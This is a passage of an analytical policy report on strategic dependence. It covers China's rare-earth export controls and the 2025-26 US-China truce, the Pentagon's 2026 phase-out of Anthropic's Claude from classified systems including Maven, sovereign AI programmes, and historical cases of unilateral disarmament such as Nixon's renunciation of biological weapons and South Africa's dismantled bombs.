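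Refining is more concentrated than mining because a mine can sell its ore unrefined, and for years the main American mine sold its ore to China. A refinery needs specialised equipment that few companies outside China make, and it must handle toxic and sometimes radioactive waste. China has also restricted exports of its processing technology since at least 2002, and banned them in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its tax system also favours Chinese companies at the next stage, magnet making. They can reclaim the 13% value-added tax on their raw materials when they export the magnets, while foreign magnet makers that buy the same materials from China cannot.

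### What chipmakers need

Lithography machines use rare-earth magnets in the motors and magnetic levitation systems that position their parts, according to TrendForce. Toolmakers use yttrium oxide to coat parts exposed to plasma, according to Sourceability's *Rare earth supply constraints tighten as new export controls pass* (2026), and chipmakers use cerium oxide to polish wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that the motors in data centres' hard drives, fans and cooling systems contain rare-earth magnets.

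The quantities are small, and a shortage would probably slow chipmaking before stopping it. Richard Thurston, who runs Great Lakes Semiconductor, told Jackson, Lampert and colleagues that a lack of yttrium would raise costs and lengthen production times but was unlikely to cause immediate shutdowns. When China widened its controls in October 2025, Taiwan's economics ministry expected "no significant impact" on the island's chip plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan says its chip fabs are safe from China's rare-earth crackdown*. One reason the ministry gave was that Taiwan bought most of its rare-earth products from Europe, Japan and the United States. But suppliers in those places may also depend on China. Johnston notes that the rare-earth compounds the United States imports from Japan, Estonia and Malaysia are made from materials produced in Australia, China and elsewhere.

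### The licence rules of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium, scandium and yttrium. The law firm Pillsbury says the rule also covered their alloys, oxides and compounds, and magnets containing them. Exporters had to wait while officials processed their applications, and magnet exports fell sharply in April and May. Exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere ran short of magnets within weeks, and some temporarily closed production lines. The Trump administration then negotiated a 90-day truce to restart shipments, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a brief from the think tank CSIS.

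China later approved many of the applications, and its magnet exports were higher in 2025 than in 2024, but its exports of the seven controlled elements fell. CSIS reports that China sent the United States 17 tons of yttrium in the eight months after the controls began, down from 333 tons in the eight months before. Magnet exports also recovered unevenly. In November 2025, shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11% lower.

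Dysprosium and terbium prices outside China also rose far above Chinese prices, which made it more attractive to produce them elsewhere but gave Chinese magnet makers a further advantage in the meantime.

Sanderson doubts that China designed the April rules purely as a weapon, since it needs heavy rare earths itself and gets many of them from Myanmar. A rebel army there had seized the main mining area and put a 20% levy on exports, and in March 2025 shipments to China were 89% lower than a year earlier. China restricted its own exports of heavy rare earths the following month, perhaps partly to keep scarce material at home.

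The licences also let China gather information about supply chains. Applicants have to give a Chinese ministry details of their products and customers, and German carmakers had to promise with each batch of magnets that they would not use them for military purposes. Sanderson argues that China now knows more about some Western supply chains than the companies in them do. This is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described.

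### The October rules

On 9 October 2025, three weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, China announced much wider rare-earth controls. They added five more rare earths and covered equipment and technology for every stage from mining to recycling. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), the most far-reaching part, applied to goods made outside China.

Under this notice, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to send certain goods between countries outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. These goods included magnets, parts containing them, and the metal targets chipmakers use to deposit thin films. The notice also covered goods that foreign companies made from Chinese rare earths using Chinese refining or magnet technology. Officials would normally have refused licences for military users and for companies at least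 half owned by a blacklisted firm. They would have decided case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, making memory chips with at least 256 layers, or developing AI with potential military uses.

At that threshold, $20 worth of Chinese dysprosium would bring a $20,000 motor under China's export controls. The rule may not have applied to complete machines, but if it did, a $380 million EUV machine would need to contain $380,000 worth. Spare parts were therefore more exposed than complete machines.

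Chinese lawyers compared the notice to the American foreign direct product rule. The notice's ownership test also resembled the affiliates rule the US issued on 29 September, which extended American blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

The IEA estimates that full use of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, nearly half of it in the car industry. The estimate counts the full value of products that depend on rare earths, though the rare earths themselves are worth a tiny fraction of that, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The main clauses on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December but never did.

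### What each side gave up

The United States threatened a 100% tariff in reply. Officials negotiated in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, according to Fortune (2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the American account of the deal:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Suspended the October controls and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year |
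| Tariffs | Suspended its retaliatory tariffs since March 2025 | Cut tariffs by 10 percentage points and kept larger ones suspended |
| Shipping | Lifted its retaliatory measures | Suspended measures against Chinese shipping |
| Other promises | Buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year, curb fentanyl chemicals, end investigations of American chip companies | Keep some tariff exemptions for another year |
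| Left in place | The April licence rules | The controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools |

On technology, each government mostly gave up a restriction it had announced within the previous five weeks and kept its older ones. Johnston reports that China gave general licences to selected exporters while the April rules stayed in force. The White House therefore overstated the change when it described the promised licences as the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls dating back to 2023.

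Shortages continued under the truce. In February 2026 American chipmakers were waiting for licences for scandium, which they use in 5G phone components, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Nation Thailand's *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* reported that one coatings company had run out of yttrium oxide and another was turning away smaller customers, but that the shortages had not yet directly hurt chip or jet engine production.

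#### Nexperia

The deal also covered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips for cars. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major company decisions because it feared that the owner would move production and know-how out of Europe. China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. In the truce, China agreed to allow the exports again, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

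Nexperia's chips are cheap and use old technology, so they would never have appeared on a list of strategic chokepoints. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to test and approve a replacement before using it, and their stocks ran out before they could do that. A product with several makers can therefore still be a chokepoint for a few weeks.

### The extensions of 2026

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a two-month extension, to 10 January 2027. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said in an interview that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm products. The US government extended the suspension of its affiliates rule to the same date, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates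 Rule* (2026).

AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China extended its side of the truce on 9 November. The extension covers the October notice on foreign-made goods, according to Global Trade Alert's database entry *China*. The April licence rules were still in force at the start of December, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reported.

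### How far retaliation has limited American controls

The affiliates rule would have made it much harder for blacklisted Chinese companies to buy through subsidiaries. Its suspension is the clearest case of the United States suspending a technology control under Chinese pressure. The White House listed it among the concessions in the same document that lists the suspension of China's October controls, and the two suspensions have since run concurrently.

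Claims of a broader effect rest on inference. CSIS judges that China's controls have "repeatedly restrained" American use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls, but in that passage it doesn't name a control that officials dropped. Rhodium Group's claim is a forecast that American policy will be muddled, partly because of fear of retaliation. Officials may well have shelved other measures without announcing it, which would leave little public trace.

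The rule of 19 November 2026 on rented chips is the strongest evidence against a broad effect. The US government issued it days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, when the rare-earth suspension was due to expire in less than two months. Rhodium calls it the biggest tightening of technology controls in Trump's second term. China had already extended the suspension before the rule was issued, so the extension can't be used to judge how China reacted to it.

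A decision on other metals is more informative. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in 2024, then suspended the ban a year later as part of the truce. On 24 November 2026, five days after the chip rule took effect, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A ban on sales to American military users remained. China could have let the suspension lapse instead. But American officials had barely begun to apply the chip rule, so China may be waiting to see how strict they are.

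### Japan since 2010

China's 2010 dispute with Japan is a longer test of how fast this kind of leverage weakens. After a collision involving a Chinese fishing boat in disputed waters, China temporarily stopped rare-earth exports to Japan, though it never admitted to an embargo. The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. The dispute caused only part of this rise, which began before the collision, and China was also limiting exports to every country through quotas. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization in 2012 and won in 2014.

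Japan reacted quickly. In 2011 a state agency put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company that mines rare earths in Australia and refines them in Malaysia. Japanese manufacturers learned to use less rare earth material, and the country's demand is now 30% below its 2010 level, according to the IEA. Japan later invested in projects in Namibia and France. In May 2025, 14 years after Japan's first investment, Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide.

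China's share of the world's rare-earth mining fell from well over 90% in 2010 to 69% in 2025. But it still refined more than 90% of the world's rare earths in 2023, and its share of magnet production rose from about 50% in 2005 to 94% in 2024. Much of the new ore from other countries went to Chinese refineries, so new mines did little to reduce China's leverage.

In January 2026 China was still supplying about 76% of Japan's rare-earth imports. That month it banned exports to Japan of goods that could strengthen the Japanese military, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would help defend Taiwan from an attack. It then banned such sales to 20 Japanese companies and put another 20 on a watch list. Japan imported 82% less dysprosium and 74% less yttrium in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, according to figures from the newspaper Nikkei that Sourceability cites.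 Japan had tried harder than any other country to reduce its dependence on China, but more than 15 years after the first embargo it was still vulnerable in heavy rare earths.

#### Why substitution was slow

China can slow substitution by selling cheaply. Sanderson reports that large increases in China's production quotas in 2023 and 2024 lowered prices and made foreign projects less profitable. Investors know this can happen again, so they want a guaranteed price before they build. Lynas has agreed to supply Japan with 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium and praseodymium at no less than $110 a kilogram. At the average 2025 price of $69, that guarantee would cost buyers an extra $205 million a year, though prices rose above $110 in February 2026.

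A second source of rare earths would cost little for the economy as a whole. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value. For illustration, if a car contained $100 worth of them, tripling their price would add $200 to its cost. But a carmaker that pays more while its competitors don't is at a disadvantage until the next embargo, so companies tend to wait for governments to act.

Governments are now spending much more. CSIS counts over $7.3 billion in American commitments, and Sanderson reports plans for up to 50,000 tonnes of annual magnet capacity in the United States by 2030, compared with imports of about 3,000 tonnes. The IEA expects China's share of refining to fall to 70% by 2035 if planned refineries open on time. By then, existing producers outside China would meet only about a quarter of other countries' refining needs and less than a fifth of their magnet needs, even with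 their planned expansions. New companies could add to this supply, but many of their projects still lack funding.

A stockpile would work much sooner. The IEA estimates that stockpiling a year's supply for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million, which is tiny compared with the value of the production it would protect. But buyers would have to build the stockpile while China was still selling to them, and Chinese officials can tell from licence applications roughly how much each customer uses.

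### Deterrence now, escape later

Mutual dependence can discourage two countries from cutting off each other's supplies, but it also gives each a reason to stop depending on the other. The evidence supports both effects, over different periods. Since November 2025 neither government has revived the export rules it suspended in the truce, and both have extended the suspensions. This is good evidence of deterrence, but it covers only 13 months and a short list of measures. Both governments also had other reasons to keep the truce, including tariffs and soybean sales.

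Both countries are already trying to end their dependence on each other, but this will take many years. The United States started paying for refineries and magnet factories within months of the April controls, and China had been working on its own chips and lithography machines for years. Japan's experience suggests that replacing China in heavy rare earths takes well over a decade, though the United States is spending more and can build on what Lynas has learned. If Chinese factories start using Chinese-made EUV machines in volume in the mid-2030s, both countries' leverage could weaken at around the same time. That would leave perhaps a decade in which each can still do the other serious harm.

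The published terms of the truce cover soybeans, fentanyl and shipping but set no limits on AI models. China used its rare earths to get American restrictions suspended. If it got the chip controls suspended the same way, it would have more to gain from building more powerful AI, and a halt would be less attractive.

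## The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude and gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. The department replaced Claude with other American models and never tried to do without AI altogether. Even so, the case is a rare example of how a military came to depend on an AI model and how long removing it took.

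### How the department came to rely on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, began supplying a special version called Claude Gov through its partners' platforms in March 2025, and won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million that July. A company spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) said that Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

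Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He presumably meant for classified work, since the department's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, had Google's Gemini.

The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic's terms let the department use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough to operate lethal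 weapons by itself.

The department objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the people operating it. This is a reasonable worry, though Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It could not see the department's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once the department had it.

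On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's wording. Otherwise he would either bar the company as a security risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat makes sense only if the department badly wanted to keep the model.

### What the government ordered

Anthropic refused, and the government issued a series of orders within a week:

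| Date in 2026 | Order | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump's directive | All agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for heavy users such as the Defense Department |
| 27 February | Hegseth's directive | Military contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic at once |
| 3 March | Supply-chain-risk designations under two laws | Anthropic's exclusion from sensitive military procurement, even as a subcontractor |
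| 5 March | Memo from the department's chief information officer | Removal from all the department's systems within 180 days, and a ban written into all its contracts |

The law that the California court examined defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. When Congress passed it, lawmakers were worried about attackers exploiting a globalised technology industry. Hegseth's directive went much further than the formal designation, because it covered business that had nothing to do with the military. It also required contractors to drop Claude immediately, but told Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

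Several defence technology companies dropped Claude, according to Capital Brief. Microsoft interpreted the order more narrowly and said all its customers except the Pentagon could still use Claude through its products, The Jerusalem Post reported.

Civilian agencies moved fast. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet know which of its work depended on Claude.

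### Claude in the Maven targeting system

The Defense Department had a harder job because Claude was part of the Maven Smart System. Maven, built by the American company Palantir, combines large amounts of classified data to help officers find targets and decide which to strike first. The war with Iran began on 28 February, one day after Trump's order.

The most detailed claims about Claude's role in the war come from unnamed sources. According to Capital Brief, they told the Washington Post that Claude was embedded in Maven while it supplied real-time targeting and target priorities for the campaign. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, says Maven relied on many prompts and workflows built with Claude.

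Named officials have confirmed parts of this. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of digital technology and AI, estimated that the department would need over a month even to start moving away from Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) described those products as in use in operations in Iran. Michael has since said that Maven needed to be moved to other models. So it is fairly safe to say that the US military used Claude in Maven and kept using it in wartime after the president had banned it. Claude's contribution to any particular strike is much less certain.

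#### How long removal took

Stanley's estimate means the change in Maven could hardly have begun before the second half of April. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the department had finished with Maven "months ago", so it had probably finished by early July. The whole job would then have been completed roughly two to four months after the order.

Other systems took longer. The 180 days ran out on 1 September, and on 10 September Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved, with the rest due by the end of the month. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

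Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had written the memo that justified removing Claude, and Sankar's company sells Maven. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, faster than either. But frontier models improve quickly, and almost any model from the summer of 2026 would compare well with one the department had installed months earlier, so his comment is weak evidence of what the department lost by switching.

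In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work, news reports cited by the California court indicated that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which had begun removing Anthropic's products a month earlier. It is unclear from Sankar's statement whether the agency still has Mythos.

### The court rulings

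Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. The court was reluctant to manage how the department got "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

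The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The final order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

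On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

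Neither court questioned the department's right to choose another supplier, so a victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back into Maven. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If unpredictability alone were enough to exclude a model from military systems, it would exclude ChatGPT and Grok too. The government's case against Claude in particular therefore depended on whether it trusted Anthropic.

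### Changing supplier and giving up AI

Replacing the model inside a system like Maven requires retesting each workflow that uses it. Engineers write prompts and workflows by trial and error to suit one model's behavior, and another model may misinterpret an instruction or return its answer in a format that the next program can't use. The testing is slow because a mistake could send a missile to the wrong building.

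A substitute also needs security approval, which took 18 months for Anthropic. At that pace, vetting an unknown company from March 2026 would have taken until September 2027, a year after the deadline. The department avoided this delay because it already had other large suppliers. It had signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Google and xAI in July, and OpenAI announced a further deal within hours of the ban. Generals were also calling small defence AI companies by April 2026, according to Stone (2026) in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. On 31 August the department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

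Staff who have learned to question one chatbot and check its answers can soon do the same with another, so they could carry over most of their skills. Giving up AI would require the older skills that it replaced. One official told Vincent, anonymously, that staff had to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. After a few years under such a rule, an office will have fewer people who have ever done the work without AI, because some will have left and new recruits won't have learned.

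Another anonymous official said that using Claude at home took 20 minutes for work that took four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression. GenAI.mil also had AI, but it lacked the agents and email connections that made the home version useful. If the difference is anywhere near typical, a fairly modest restriction on how people use AI can remove much of the benefit.

In the targeting cell that Späth describes, 20 people with AI do work that would otherwise take 2,000. If removing one model left the cell without AI for a month, the army would need 1,980 more people for that month, but if it gave up AI, it would need them permanently. The Pentagon avoided even a temporary gap by keeping Claude until a replacement was ready, which a country giving up AI cannot do.

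Rivals' behaviour also matters much more in the second case. An army that switches from Claude to ChatGPT is about as fast as before, whatever China does. If it returns to manual targeting while China keeps its software, it may lose a war it would otherwise have won. The US and Chinese presidents reportedly agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but a military could honour that agreement without giving up any of its systems.

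The Pentagon case therefore provides a rough lower limit on the difficulty of withdrawal. The department had several good substitutes, a compliant supplier and a president demanding speed, but it still needed more than six months to remove one company's models from its classified systems.

### Countries that depend on foreign models

Most governments have no domestic company that could replace an American or Chinese supplier. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) distinguishes two responses, strong and weak AI sovereignty. A country with strong sovereignty gets all its data, chips, skilled people and energy for AI domestically, while one with weak sovereignty lets trusted allies control some of them. Frazier argues that most countries had accepted weak sovereignty until the United States began to look unreliable, particularly when its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted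 the world into three tiers. Eighteen countries had more or less free access to American chips, most others faced caps, and about 25 were effectively banned. Although the rule never took full effect, allies had already seen which tier they were in.

Companies have restricted access too. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in China or other countries where it doesn't offer its services, wherever those companies operated. The same month, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit was using them to store and analyse Palestinians' phone calls. Unnamed sources said the unit had already begun moving its data and planned to use Amazon instead. Much as in the Pentagon's case, a supplier objected to how its services were used and the customer looked for another supplier.

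Access to Mythos was uneven from the start. Anthropic briefed senior American officials before releasing it outside the company, then gave access to selected partners. Because Mythos finds security flaws, a government that has to wait for it is vulnerable to whoever gets it first.

Allies who buy complete systems have even less control. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so an American order about which models Palantir may use could also affect NATO's headquarters.

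#### What sovereign AI programmes have achieved

"Sovereign AI" programmes, through which governments support models and data centres at home, have produced usable models but have not yet ended any country's reliance on foreign suppliers. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. But K2.5 performed close to GPT-5, while Apertus was nearer to the open models Meta released in 2024. This is partly because its developers had other priorities, including full openness about the data and coverage of many languages, but the gap also suggests that a government can supply the compute and still lack the know-how.

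South Korea set a higher target, choosing five teams in 2025 to build models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped one of them, the internet company Naver, after finding that Naver's model processed images with trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. France's Mistral has done better commercially, and in September 2025 investors led by ASML valued it at €11.7 billion.

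Language gives smaller countries a reason to keep developing their own models even if they never reach the frontier. Frazier notes that models trained mostly on English do markedly worse in Arabic, Thai or Punjabi. A national model can be worth having for schools and public offices even if it can't replace Claude in a targeting system.

### Whether dependence could enforce restraint

A supplying state might try to use this dependence to make its customers slow down or withdraw AI from sensitive uses. How much power it has depends on where the model runs:

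| How the customer gets the model | What the supplier can take away | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Over the internet, from the supplier's data centre | All access, at once | Nothing |
| A closed model installed on the customer's own systems | Future versions and support | The installed model |
| Downloaded open weights | Future versions | The model, and the right to modify it |

Claude Gov was in the middle row, which is why Anthropic could not have stopped the Pentagon from using it during the war. A customer in that position gradually falls behind. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a customer stuck with an old model would be limited after 11 months to tasks a quarter as long as the newest models could handle.

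The pressure can work where the supplier can cut off a service at once and nobody else can replace it. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and resumed the day Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. That case involved intelligence rather than AI models, and few governments would be as easy to move as Ukraine, which was fighting for survival.

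AI models are much easier to replace. Anthropic tried to restrict two uses of its model and lost the customer because, as Hegseth pointed out, other companies had never raised such concerns. The US government could keep customers from switching to a less restrictive American company by imposing the same limits on all of them. But it could not stop a foreign ministry from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would be a perfectly good substitute for much of the ministry's work, though a poorer one for some of it.

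Such pressure would also fall on the wrong countries, since those that depend most on American models are mostly not building frontier models and have little development to halt. China is building them, but it runs its own models. Cutting off a customer might limit how that country uses AI, but it would barely affect the race between the United States and China.

Frazier expects dependence on foreign suppliers to push governments towards building their own AI, and thinks this dependence is unlikely to last. The first prediction seems right, and the dispute with Anthropic can only have given governments more reason to build their own. If the president of the United States can order his own government to stop using an American company's products in an afternoon, foreign governments have no reason to assume that their access is safe.

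The second part is more doubtful, at least for the next several years. Apertus was trained on Nvidia chips, and a country that replaces Claude with its own model still has to buy the hardware to run it. The country becomes less dependent on AI models, which several companies supply, but more dependent on chips, which very few supply. Washington would therefore have more power over the country's next training run than it ever had over its use of Claude.

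## Countries that gave up weapons their rivals kept

No country has yet given up advanced AI, so the closest precedents are military. Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit a weapon, as with warships in 1922, but a few governments have given one up while a rival kept it. The United States abandoned biological weapons in 1969, and South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs two decades later. Ukraine and Libya gave up capabilities that were much harder to use than those, and opponents of disarmament now cite both countries as warnings.

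### American biological weapons

In 1969 the United States had an arsenal of biological weapons based on anthrax, tularaemia and other diseases, and a weapons production plant in Arkansas. The Soviet Union had its own programme, but American intelligence knew little about it. On 25 November President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up these weapons and limit its research to defence. He didn't make this conditional on anything the Soviet Union did.

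Nixon publicly warned that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the epidemics a red herring, because none of the diseases in the American arsenal spread from person to person. It also doubts that Nixon's decision to give up the weapons had much to do with a 1968 accident in Utah that killed 3,000 sheep, since the army had been testing nerve gas, a chemical weapon.

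The reasons officials gave one another were more practical. Their review took about six months and found that biological weapons depended heavily on the weather and worked slowly, since victims take days to fall ill. The United States also did not need them as a deterrent. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire he would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, added that the United States had a strong interest in keeping other countries from getting such cheap weapons. *Biological warfare* finds this fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" a more plausible motive than the sheep.

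American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on an enormous scale, but Nixon gave them up because they added little to thousands of nuclear warheads. In the two-country game, a country that restrains itself while its rival builds drops from 2 points to 0. The United States stood to lose almost nothing by restraining itself in 1969, so Nixon could act without knowing what the Soviet Union would do.

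#### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The American government accepted these terms partly because it had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, so any Soviet compliance would be a gain. Inspection would also have been difficult, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow anthrax in the same tanks.

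The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed, wrongly, that the American renunciation of biological weapons was a lie. With no inspectors on either side, they had no good way to check.

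In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

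American restraint did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop making biological weapons, and the Soviets cheated for well over a decade before anyone could prove it. But the United States never resumed making these weapons, even after it learned that the Soviets had cheated. Its nuclear weapons protected it from a Soviet biological attack as well as they had in 1969.

### South Africa's six bombs

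Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, gives the fullest insider account of the nuclear weapons programme. South Africa first studied nuclear explosives for mining and construction. By 1978 it wanted a deterrent, because Portugal had left Angola and Mozambique, Cuban troops were arriving in Angola, and an arms embargo was limiting the weapons it could buy.

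The bombs were simple "gun-type" devices, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The programme cost less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million. South Africa planned to use the bombs mainly as a diplomatic tool:

1. In peacetime, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had them.
2. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would tell the United States or other powers in private.
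3. If they still did not help, it would announce the bombs or test one underground.

The plan never went beyond its first step. The government ruled out using the bombs in battle, which it expected would bring massive retaliation.

Stumpf blames American pressure for pushing South Africa towards the bomb. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor that was under international inspection, and it did not refund South Africa's payment until 1981. He argues that Washington lost what little leverage it had as a result. That is plausible, but the cut-off can't have started the programme if the government decided to build a deterrent as early as 1974. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, gave that date, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*.

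#### Why de Klerk ended it

In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola, and South Africa accepted independence for Namibia, the territory between them. F. W. de Klerk became South Africa's president in September 1989, and the Berlin Wall fell two months later. The CIA's *South Africa*, an intelligence note from 1993, repeats his explanation that the country gave up its nuclear weapons because regional threats had fallen.

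The government was also changing. De Klerk meant to negotiate an end to apartheid and bring the country out of isolation, and joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would help. Stumpf says earlier governments had seen no point in joining, because the country would have remained isolated without domestic reform.

Some British and American officials suspected that white leaders also did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bombs. South African History Online reports that the surviving records don't settle whether this was a motive and that most participants denied it. Because the threat, the president and the country's political future all changed within about 15 months, historians can't easily separate their effects. Van Wyk and Möser (2019) attribute the decision to both domestic and regional causes, and say that events in Eastern Europe also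 influenced it.

#### The order of steps

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves dismantling in principle |
| 1 February 1990 | The plant that enriched uranium for the bombs closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk confirms the order in writing |
| July 1990 | Engineers begin taking the first bomb apart |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 6 September 1991 | The last bomb uranium is back in storage |
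| 16 September 1991 | South Africa accepts full inspections |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament that the bombs existed |

South Africa stopped production first, then destroyed the weapons, and admitted to them only 18 months after the last step was finished. A retired academic audited the dismantling, but no foreigner saw it. The NPT did not require a new member to reveal a programme it had already ended. De Klerk did not disclose the weapons until after the whites-only referendum of March 1992 on his reforms, which the Mail & Guardian attributes to his fear of antagonising conservatives.

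#### What the inspectors could check

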